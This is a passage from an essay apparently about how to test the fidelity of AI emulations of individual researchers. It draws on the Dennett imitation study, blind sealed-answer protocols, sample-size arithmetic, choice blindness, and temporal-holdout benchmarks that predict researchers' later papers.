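The experts picked out Dennett's answer 51% of the time, while the researchers had expected at least 80%. Even 51% may overstate how well the experts recognized his thinking, because two questions contained a giveaway. Dennett referred to the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor as "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model almost always used their surnames. The experts were right 80% and 76% of the time on those questions, and about 44% of the time on the other eight. However, each question included four answers by the model, and the experts chose each of these only about 12% of the time on average, so a typical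 answer by the model was far less convincing than Dennett's own.

Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* quotes Dennett as saying that most of the machine's answers were "pretty good", though a few were nonsense or got his views wrong, and that the best included a few he would "sign on to without further ado". But he wasn't judging blind, because he had written the other answers himself. He and the experts could also compare each answer with positions he had already taken, which judges can't do for a problem he never worked on.

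### Authors who rated their own models

Alexey Turchin, who hopes models of people can lead to a kind of digital immortality, has rated a model of himself. He calls it a sideload, meaning a model that a living person keeps correcting. Its prompt contains more than 400 rules about his traits and most important memories, along with chat logs, abstracts of his papers and a sample of his stream of thought. It outputs his imagined thoughts and surroundings as well as his speech. Turchin put its factual accuracy at about 70%, its likeness to his manner at 20%, and its novel insights at nearly zero.

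He had no obvious reason to be so hard on his own work, which makes the low ratings more believable. But he knew he was reading his sideload, and he had already shaped it to suit him. In its prompt, he kept a list of expressions it had used that he disliked, and he saved its best replies there too. The insight rating also measures quality rather than fidelity, since a dull answer might be exactly what he would have said that day.

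For *AUTOGEN*, Mann, Earp and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on their own academic papers. They trained three models on one author's papers each, and a fourth on the papers of all three. The models' output varied more in quality than ordinary GPT-3's, and many of the texts were better in style, overall quality and new ideas. *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs*, a reply to critics, explains that the team evaluated the models informally, by having them draft introductions from a title and abstract.

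The reply ends with a sentence, written by one of the models, recommending that academics engage with the technology instead of trying to restrict it. The team endorses this conclusion, but plenty of people who have never read these authors would too, so the team's agreement is hardly evidence that the model had learned how the authors think. The team could have learned more from the models it already had by asking each author to mark unlabelled texts from their own model, their colleagues' models, the combined model and ordinary GPT-3.

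### A protocol for unseen problems

A blind review for the decision theorist could work as follows:

1. Someone outside the project chooses short problems that she has never worked on, each of which calls for a decision.
2. She writes down her decision on each one, her main reason and what would change her mind. A third person locks these answers away before she sees any others.
3. The third person gets one answer to each problem from her emulation, from the same model without her writings, and from emulations of two of her colleagues. All four have the same reading material and length limit, and nobody may ask for a second attempt.
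4. Another model rewrites everything in neutral prose.
5. After a few weeks, she marks each answer as endorsed, plausible or foreign. Only then does she find out where it came from.

"Endorsed" means she would give this answer for this reason. "Plausible" means she can imagine having reached this view, though she doesn't hold it. "Foreign" means she wouldn't have reasoned this way, even if the answer is right. She should mark separately whether she thinks the answer is correct, because otherwise she may endorse an excellent argument that she would never have come up with.

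The second step has already been tried on a small scale with surveys. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, Chan, Di and colleagues (2025) had 88 online workers answer questions themselves before they saw what a model of them had predicted. Where the model was confident enough to answer for them, its predictions were off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. Without the workers' independent answers, the researchers would have had to rely on whether people found the predictions acceptable.

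The original's sealed answer records what she thinks at the time, while her marks come closer to her considered view. Dennett, for instance, later wished he had added a sentence to his answer about robots and beliefs. If she endorses an emulation's answer that disagrees with her sealed one, the emulation may have found the view she would have reached with more thought, or it may have persuaded her of one she wouldn't have reached herself.

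### How many problems the test needs

Such tests can easily be too small. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a chatbot from ten years of the lead author's private messages. Twenty of his friends then chatted with both him and the chatbot, without knowing that one was an AI, and guessed which one was him. Thirteen got it right. Random guessing would produce a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, about 26% of the time, so the test can't show whether his friends could tell them apart. If his friends can identify him 65% of the time, a test would need about 85 rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting that ability.

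The decision theorist's first comparison is between her emulation and the generic model. Suppose that out of every 100 problems, she would endorse both answers on 25, only the emulation's on 25, only the generic model's on 10, and neither on 40. She would then endorse the emulation's answers 50% of the time and the generic model's 35% of the time. Only the 35 problems (25 + 10) on which she endorses exactly one answer help show which model is closer to her.

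Let d be the share of such problems (0.35) and g the gap between the two endorsement rates (0.15). The number of problems needed is roughly

n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²))² ÷ g²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. Here, n = (1.96 × 0.592 + 0.84 × 0.572)² ÷ 0.0225, or about 120.

| She endorses only the emulation | She endorses only the generic model | Gap | Problems needed |
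|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 5% | 30 points | 33 |
| 25% | 10% | 15 points | 120 |
| 20% | 15% | 5 points | 1,100 |

Ten problems, as in the Dennett experiment, would almost certainly be too few. The original researcher would endorse exactly one of the two answers on only three or four of them, and a significant result requires at least six such problems, all favouring the emulation (2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 3%).

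With 120 problems, she would write 120 answers and mark 480. At ten minutes for each answer she writes and two for each one she marks, this would take 36 hours, or about a working week. That is reasonable for answers of a paragraph or two. She couldn't do the same for 120 memos that each take a month, so the review tests only the emulation's short answers to new problems, and her colleagues still need the checks for drift and accumulated error.

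The comparison with emulated colleagues is harder. Suppose she endorses the answers from one colleague's emulation 45% of the time. Ten of her own emulation's 15 points over the generic model may then come from approaching a problem as a decision theorist would, and only five from resembling her in particular. Detecting a five-point gap could take over 1,000 problems. It would be better to have the colleague seal answers too, and to use only the problems on which she and the colleague disagree. The gap should be much wider there if her emulation has captured anything specific to her. The third person must select these problems before seeing any of the models' answers, or the selection could favour one of the models.

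### Endorsing answers that were never hers

People often fail to notice when someone has altered their choices. In 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and it extends to opinions. When Hall's group secretly reversed people's answers to a survey on moral questions, 69% missed at least one of two reversals.

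Something similar may happen with writing. *Beating the Style Detector* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people edited AI drafts and rated the results authentic, but a model that compares writing styles still found traces of the AI.

Blind review avoids part of the problem, because nobody tells the decision theorist that an answer is hers. But she could make the opposite mistake and fail to recognize her own reasoning. In a 2016 experiment, people wrote arguments about reasoning problems and later evaluated one of their own that was presented as someone else's. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected it. A researcher who finds fault with everyone's arguments might well decide that her own were someone else's.

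The remedy is to measure how well she recognizes her own views. The third person can mix in some of her sealed answers, along with altered versions that reach the opposite decision for equally sensible reasons. Suppose she endorses 80% of her real answers and 30% of the reversed ones. The emulation, with 50% endorsed, is then 40% of the way from the reversed answers to the real ones ((50 − 30) ÷ (80 − 30)), while the generic model, with 35%, is only 10% of the way. If she endorses the reversed answers almost as often as her own, her marks don't measure fidelity, and her colleagues should rely on the sealed answers alone.

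### When an answer changes her mind

Suppose the original researcher sealed an answer in favour of filtering a weak teacher's labels, then read the emulation's case for voting and endorsed it. We would know from her sealed answer that she changed her mind, but not whether she would have done so without reading the emulation's case.

To find out how much the argument influenced her, the third person can have her mark the decision before she sees the reasons and again afterward. If her mark changes from "foreign" to "endorsed", the argument probably persuaded her. One of her two critics could then give her the best reply to the argument, and she could mark the decision once more a week later. If she still endorses it, it is reasonable to treat the decision as her considered answer.

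The generic model is again a useful control. If its arguments change her mind as often as the emulation's do, the emulation's success comes from the persuasiveness of the underlying model. She should also receive the answers to each problem in random order and on different days, because one strong argument could affect how she marks the next three.

### Recognizing her own phrases

Neutral prose removes most of an author's style, but a model may also repeat whole phrases. In the Dennett experiment, the model's answers contained about 38 different five-word strings from his writings per 1,000 words, compared with about 24 in Dennett's own answers. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the model may have been more prone to his favourite phrasings than he was.

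Newer models can copy much more than that. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), Grok 4.1 exactly reproduced 38 sentences by the authors it was impersonating, and GPT 5.2 Pro reproduced 13. Telling the models not to copy reduced these counts to two and one, but hardly helped with Gemini 3 Pro. A builder should therefore give the instruction and search the answers for matching strings before the decision theorist sees them.

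After marking each answer, the original researcher can guess whether it came from the emulation. If she identifies the emulation no more often than chance, recognition is unlikely to explain her marks. If she does better than chance, the result is harder to interpret, because she may have picked out the emulation simply by agreeing with it. She should therefore explain each guess. An explanation like "it uses my predictor example" is a reason to discard the mark, but "it asks what an informed opponent would do" may describe the kind of judgment the emulation was supposed to learn.

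### Judging work outside her field

The decision theorist may not know enough about neural networks to judge the best answers. She might mark a sound method as foreign because she has never heard of it, or endorse a bad one because its argument sounds familiar.

She needs a fourth option, "can't judge", and her colleagues should report how often she uses it for each source. They can also give her a short briefing on each problem before she seals her answer. Someone who hasn't seen the models' answers should write the briefing, because otherwise it might emphasise facts that favour one of them. For longer work, a machine learning researcher can check the technical claims and identify where the argument could have gone another way. She is then given the facts and judges only those choices, such as whether she would have given up on a proof after the second failed attempt, without having to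 verify the proof herself.

Some problems will still take a month to study. The original researcher could do that for one or two of them. That is far too few for statistics, but it might reveal an obvious failure, such as an emulation that never questions an assumption she rejected in the first week.

### When the original is dead

Once the original has died, they can no longer write new sealed answers or say which views they endorse. Others have to judge instead, and it matters who they are. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used ten years of a volunteer's private messages to build five imitations, all based on a small language model. Judges ranked the volunteer's real replies alongside the imitations. Seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real replies first most often. Five strangers who had read a short profile significantly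 preferred one of the imitations to the real person. Strangers can evidently judge whether a reply sounds human, but that isn't enough to judge whether it sounds like a particular person.

These were chat messages about topics like films and city life. For research, the best judges would probably be people who had argued with the original about unfinished work. Knowing the published writings well may not be enough, since the experts on Dennett did hardly better than the blog readers, although many of those readers had philosophy degrees.

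The decision theorist's colleagues can prepare for this while she is alive. When she marks the 480 answers, each colleague can try to predict her marks without seeing them. If a colleague predicts 75% of the marks correctly, and always guessing her most common mark would get 50%, that colleague's later verdicts deserve some weight. The exercise would also show which colleagues mostly project their own views onto her.

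The original researcher could also leave sealed, unpublished answers to problems that no emulation has attempted, and future builders could use these answers to test stronger models.

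## Predicting a researcher's later work from the earlier work

In a temporal holdout, builders make an emulation from a researcher's work up to a chosen date, then score it on what the researcher published afterwards. Nearly all researchers have left dated papers to test against, while few have left sealed answers. The test takes none of the original's time and still works when the original is dead.

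### How a temporal holdout works

For the decision theorist, the test could go like this:

1. Her colleagues choose a cutoff, such as the end of 2023, and build the emulation only from what she had written by then.
2. They take a later paper and write down the problem it deals with. Suppose her 2025 paper asks how a committee should combine the forecasts of experts who have a stake in its decision.
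3. They give the emulation this problem and ask how she would approach it.
4. Someone who has read the paper scores how closely the two approaches match.
5. They repeat the last two steps with the same model without her writings, and again with another researcher's writings in place of hers.

The second step is easy to get wrong. If her colleagues mention in the problem statement that experts exaggerate when they know how the committee weighs their forecasts, they give away half of her approach. They also have to choose a model that wasn't trained on the paper.

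*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method of freezing the evidence at one date, having a model forecast, and scoring the forecast once the outcome is known. The models work offline with a fixed set of files, so they can't look anything up. In one task, a model reads a professor's papers from 2021 to 2024 and has to pick out which of several anonymous 2025 papers, if any, the professor wrote. The paper calls such tests "semi-verifiable" because anyone can check the outcome, but the outcome only stands in for what the test is meant to measure. Similarly, the professor's published 2025 paper only stands in for what the professor would have thought, which is what fidelity concerns.

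### A test on 217 researchers

*Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* comes closest to this test. Gu and colleagues collected 3,422 first-author papers by 217 AI researchers. Doctoral students read the papers by 100 of the researchers and copied the background, motivation, approach and solution out of each introduction. Software did the same for the other 117, but less thoroughly, so the main results come from the first 100.

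Gu and colleagues then grouped each researcher's papers by topic. They used the most recent topic as the test and the earlier topics, typically about two years older, as the history. A model received the problem from a test paper and had to write an approach and a solution. In one condition, it received only the problem. In the others, it also received two papers by a different researcher, two of the researcher's own papers on earlier topics, two of the researcher's other papers on the test topic, or the test paper's real motivation and core idea.

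A small OpenAI model, GPT-5-nano, scored how similar each answer was to the real paper. A score of 5 means the same technical content, 4 means the same core idea with a different implementation, and 3 means the same problem with a different method. A model that has read the problem should therefore easily score a 3.

| Model | No history | Another researcher's papers | Own papers, earlier topics | Own papers, test topic | Real core idea |
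|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.22 | 2.94 | 3.13 | 3.44 | 3.63 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.41 | 3.19 | 3.33 | 3.59 | 3.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3.48 | 3.27 | 3.42 | 3.59 | 3.86 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.64 | 3.49 | 3.62 | 3.72 | 3.99 |

All four models answered better with the researcher's own earlier papers than with another researcher's, by 0.13 to 0.19 points, but slightly better still with no history. Gu and colleagues take the gap between the two sets of papers as evidence that models respond to who the author is. The most likely explanation is that papers on a different subject make a model's answers worse, and that the researcher's own papers do less harm because their subject is usually closer. Of the 19 models Gu and colleagues tested, none scored higher with the researcher's earlier work than without it, though GPT-3.5 tied.

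The judge model also scored five signs of a researcher's way of thinking: their starting assumptions, their preferences in trade-offs, their way of arguing, their vocabulary, and whether the answer avoids methods they reject. The last score gave the most encouraging result, since the researcher's own papers raised it for all four models, by 0.02 to 0.21 points, while another researcher's papers lowered it every time. A couple of papers may be enough to teach a model some of what a person would refuse to do. An emulation of the decision theorist could learn to reject guarantees that fail against an informed opponent long before it learns what she would try instead. The judge model's scores were generous, though, since GPT-5.1 got 4.40 out of 5 for avoiding rejected methods without knowing anything about the researcher.

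Human readers gave much lower ratings. Three senior doctoral students rated 100 answers in each setting. When GPT-5.1 had the researcher's papers on earlier topics, they judged that 9% of its answers had nothing to do with the researcher's thinking, 51% only imitated past work, 38% were failed attempts to think like the researcher, and 2% were successful. A large Qwen model had no successful answers in this setting. With papers on the test topic, the success rates were still only 4% for GPT-5.1 and 1% for Qwen.

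### What training and prompting added

Gu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the two small models. Training a separate copy for each researcher produced similarity scores of 3.21 for Llama and 3.43 for Qwen, about the same as when the models were given no history. Training one model on all the researchers, with a short profile to indicate which one to imitate, raised scores on a measure of shared words from 22.1 to 28.0 for Llama and from 23.1 to 27.2 for Qwen. But their similarity scores fell to 3.03 and 2.99, and Qwen's score for sharing the researcher's starting assumptions dropped from 3.51 to 2.71. Gu and colleagues suggest that training on many people at once averages away what is individual about each of them.

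The most successful technique needed no training. The model drafted an answer, looked up the researcher's earlier work to fill the gaps, and rewrote the draft to fit a profile of the researcher. This raised Qwen's similarity score from 3.33 to 3.64. It also raised the five thinking scores, but that gain is less impressive because the profile has the same five headings that the judge used. The higher similarity score might come from the extra rounds of revision. Testing this would require running the same steps with another researcher's profile.

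### Why the study may be too pessimistic, or not enough

Two papers are very little to work from, whereas an emulation of the decision theorist would have a book and forty papers. The standard prompt also presents the two papers as inspiration for solving the problem and doesn't instruct the model to give the solution their author would choose, so a model that ignores them and gives its best answer is following its instructions. The experiment therefore shows that a little of someone's earlier work, by itself, doesn't help a model predict their later work. It leaves open whether models can imitate a researcher when instructed to.

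The models may also have trained on the test papers, which date from 2025 or earlier. The annotators chose famous researchers and started with their most cited work. A model that has partly memorized a paper will do well without any history, which could hide a real benefit from the history. Gu and colleagues also divided the papers by topic instead of by a fixed date. They ordered the topics by average date, so some papers in the history may be newer than some of the test papers.

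A paper's introduction is also a doubtful target for prediction, because it leaves out the failed attempts. If a researcher first spent four months on the wrong method, an emulation that proposed that method would correctly predict what the researcher did but still get a low score.

The human ratings are only moderately reliable. Agreement between the three raters was 0.43, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is too low to read much into the difference between 0% and 2%, but disagreement alone is unlikely to have turned a high success rate into one this close to zero.

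### How predictable a field is

A model given the problem but none of the researcher's earlier work is predicting what the field would do. In this study, its predictions were as close to the real papers as any made with the earlier work. Two other benchmarks suggest how good such predictions can be.

In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models read recent machine learning papers on a topic and propose five ideas, for 52 topics at 12 monthly cutoffs (624 cases). A judge model looked for papers from the following months whose problems and methods closely matched those ideas. Working from a one-paragraph summary of recent research, GPT-4.1 had at least one match in 75.6% of cases. Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller and older model, had at least one in 95.4%.

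The older model probably did so well partly because its ideas were broader. Li and colleagues had a model rate how specific 832 of the forecasts were, without seeing the outcomes. Of the most specific forecasts, 20.5% had a match, compared with 40.6% of the broadest. People also disagree about what counts as a match. In an earlier version of the experiment, agreement between human annotators was only 0.135 on the same scale as before.

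An emulation could seem accurate in the same way, by making vague predictions. A prediction that the decision theorist will study "strategic behaviour under uncertainty" will be right for 2025 and nearly every other year. Her colleagues should require both the emulation's forecast and the field forecast to name the method and the main assumption.

In the other benchmark, nearly all the useful information came from the problem statement. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a research question from a 2025 paper, along with up to five earlier papers that the paper cited, and had it write a proposal. They scored the proposal by its closest match among ten similar papers from 2025, which didn't have to include the one that supplied the question. Qwen2.5-14B scored 63.0 with the question and the earlier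 papers, 62.6 with the question alone, and 51.3 with the earlier papers alone. The model that extracted the questions was told not to reveal key ideas, but questions taken from finished papers may still contain hints.

After training on papers from 2024, the same model scored 69.7. A generic forecaster can therefore improve considerably without learning anything about an individual researcher. An emulation may beat an ordinary model that lacks the researcher's history and still lose to a model trained to forecast the field.

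### Scoring an emulation against the field

Weather forecasters have a similar problem, since predicting sunshine in a desert takes no skill. They compare a forecast with a simple baseline, and the same can be done for an emulation:

skill = (emulation's score − field forecast's score) ÷ (ceiling − field forecast's score)

A skill of 0 means that the person's writings added nothing, and 100% means that the emulation did as well as possible. For GPT-5.1 in the study by Gu and colleagues, the field forecast is the score with no history, 3.64. The best available ceiling is the score when the model knew the real core idea, 3.99. With the researcher's own earlier papers it scored 3.62, so its skill was

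(3.62 − 3.64) ÷ (3.99 − 3.64) = −0.02 ÷ 0.35, or about −6%

If the baseline were a model given another researcher's papers, at 3.49, the skill would be 0.13 ÷ 0.50, or 26%. The emulation would then look moderately successful, even though its answers would be the same. Beating that baseline is a useful check, but skill should be measured against the best forecast anyone can make without information about the person.

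Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *PreScience*, found that researchers' earlier papers slightly improved predictions of their later work. They gave GPT-5 the titles and abstracts of the works most important to a future paper and asked it to write that paper's title and abstract. On a scale of 1 to 10, its average similarity to the real abstract was 5.64. Adding the authors' earlier papers raised this to 5.72. A paraphrase of the real abstract scores 10, so the earlier papers closed 0.08 of a 4.36-point gap, a skill of about 2%. They presumably added less because GPT-5 already had the works the authors would build on.

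The decision theorist's colleagues can't calculate a reliable skill for her from published papers alone. She publishes about two a year, so a cutoff at the end of 2023 leaves perhaps six papers to test on. Gu and colleagues could average over 100 researchers, which shows whether a method works in general but not whether it works for her. An earlier cutoff would leave more test papers, but the emulation would have less of her work to learn from, and the test papers would be more likely to be in the underlying model's training data.

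### Reading lists are easier to predict

Some features of a researcher's next paper are much more personal, such as which works it cites. *MUSES* tests whether software can predict those citations from the researcher's publication record alone. The software ranks 2.33 million older papers, and the main score counts only works the researcher had never cited before.

Most methods put at least one such work in their top 100 for 30% to 37% of researchers' next papers, compared with 5% for a list of the most cited papers. Rankings based on the researcher's own record were 6.3 to 6.9 times as good as rankings based on the records of other researchers with similar publications.

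This individual effect is much larger than any in the tests of research ideas, but like the next-paper questions in *MirrorMind*, it mostly concerns subject matter. Predicting what the original will read doesn't show that an emulation can predict what she will think of it.

The result could still help them build the emulation. Her own record would be a good guide to which papers on weak teachers she would pick up first, and the emulation could start with those. They shouldn't rely on her record completely, because for 36% to 58% of the papers, depending on how *MUSES* defined the works to find, none of the 24 methods had a single correct work in its top 100. A sentence or two about the new project would help a lot. With one of the main methods, adding the next paper's title turned up a correct work in another 7% to 21% of cases, and adding the abstract did so in a further 10% to 12%.

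### What a miss shows

Suppose the emulation proposes a scoring rule that rewards experts for honest forecasts, but the decision theorist's 2025 paper uses auction theory instead. The emulation may have misjudged her. Or she may have worked on a scoring rule until March 2024, when she met an auction theorist at a conference and they decided to write the paper together. In that case, an evaluator who checked only the published paper would count the emulation's answer as a miss, even though it matched the work in her notebook.

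Later work depends on many such events. Ajith and colleagues also had software predict a first author's co-authors from everything published before the paper. The best system got only about a third of them right, even though it didn't have to predict anyone who had never published. Their data leave out grants, conferences and institutions. The published record can miss influences entirely. When *MUSES* asked authors which works had shaped their papers, about one in ten of the works they named was missing from the paper's reference list.

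The ceiling is therefore well below 100%, and a wrong guess about it distorts the estimate of the emulation's skill. Suppose her colleagues turn her later work into 50 choices between possible approaches. The field forecast matches her choice 40% of the time and the emulation 52%, a gain of 12 points. If the ceiling were 100%, that would be 12 of a possible 60 points, a skill of 20%. If events outside her control limited any forecast to 70%, it would be 12 of a possible 30, a skill of 40%. With only 50 choices, the six extra matches could also be luck.

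A researcher can help estimate how accurately an emulation could predict her later work by writing down today how she would approach each problem she expects to work on. If she later publishes a different approach 30% of the time, even a perfect copy of her as she is now would match only about 70% of her papers.

A failed prediction shows almost nothing if the emulated researcher wasn't given a problem statement. In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) measured how much help models need to arrive at the main idea of a paper they haven't seen. The model asks multiple-choice questions and gives each possible answer a probability, p. A second model that knows the paper's idea picks the right answer, which counts as −log₂ p bits of help. An answer the first model gave a 50% chance counts as 1 bit, and one it gave a 1-in-8 chance counts as 3.

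For 87 recent deep learning papers, Claude Fable 5.1 needed a median of 69.9 bits, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra needed about the same. That corresponds to a chance of roughly one in 10²¹ of coming up with the idea unaided, which is a lower bound. The chance is so small because there are a great many reasonable papers that someone could write next, so it doesn't suggest that the models have bad ideas. For the same reason, the decision theorist probably could not have described her 2025 paper in 2023 either.

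Counting bits could also be a more sensitive test than counting hits, because it gives credit for coming close. Suppose a model needs 60 bits to reach the idea of her 2025 paper without her writings, 57 with another decision theorist's writings, and 52 with hers. The model needs 5 fewer bits with her writings than with her colleague's, so hers make the idea about 32 times (2⁵) as likely as her colleague's do. The number of bits for a single paper varies considerably between runs, so her colleagues would need to do several runs on each of several papers. Nobody seems to have tried this for an individual.

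The pattern of the emulation's errors can also suggest their cause. If it keeps choosing the method that most of the field would use, it has probably fallen back on the field average. If it keeps choosing what the researcher would have done in 2010, the builders may have given her early work too much weight. Errors with no clear pattern could just reflect chance events in her career.

### Better things to predict

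A researcher's published paper reflects her choice of problem, her first approach to it, and everything that happened afterwards. Chance affects the first and last of these most, so her colleagues should test how well the emulation predicts her first approach. They can give it the problem as she understood it when she began, then compare its answer with her first dated notes or earliest draft. They could also use grant applications, which researchers write before doing the work, though partly to please a funder.

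Referee reports may be even better. The decision theorist writes them alone, on problems someone else chose, and gives reasons for each verdict. If she reviews ten papers a year, she has written 200 reports after twenty years, five times as many as her papers. Most have never been public, so a model is unlikely to have trained on them. Journals also usually ask two or three people to review the same paper, so the other reports can serve as a field baseline. If an emulation predicts her objections no better than it predicts the other referees', it has only learned how referees write in general.

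The reports are confidential, so her colleagues would need permission from the journals and could use only papers that have since been published. A report also shows how she reacts to an idea, which may be weak evidence of the ideas she would have herself.

The decision theorist could also make private predictions about unfinished experiments, such as which of two training methods will work better. These would show what she thinks and, once the results are in, whether she is right. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that predicts such results more accurately than human experts, including for unpublished ideas, and is less prone than people to biases such as favouring recent work. If she tends to overrate recent methods, a faithful emulation should do the same.

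Suppose she predicts the results of 60 experiments and gets 36 right. The plain model gets 44 right and agrees with her on 36. The emulation gets 39 right and agrees with her on 45, mainly because it shares 15 of her 24 mistakes, while the plain model shares only 8. Her writings have made the model less accurate and more like her. Her colleagues could see this within weeks, as the experiments finish, instead of waiting two years for her next few papers.
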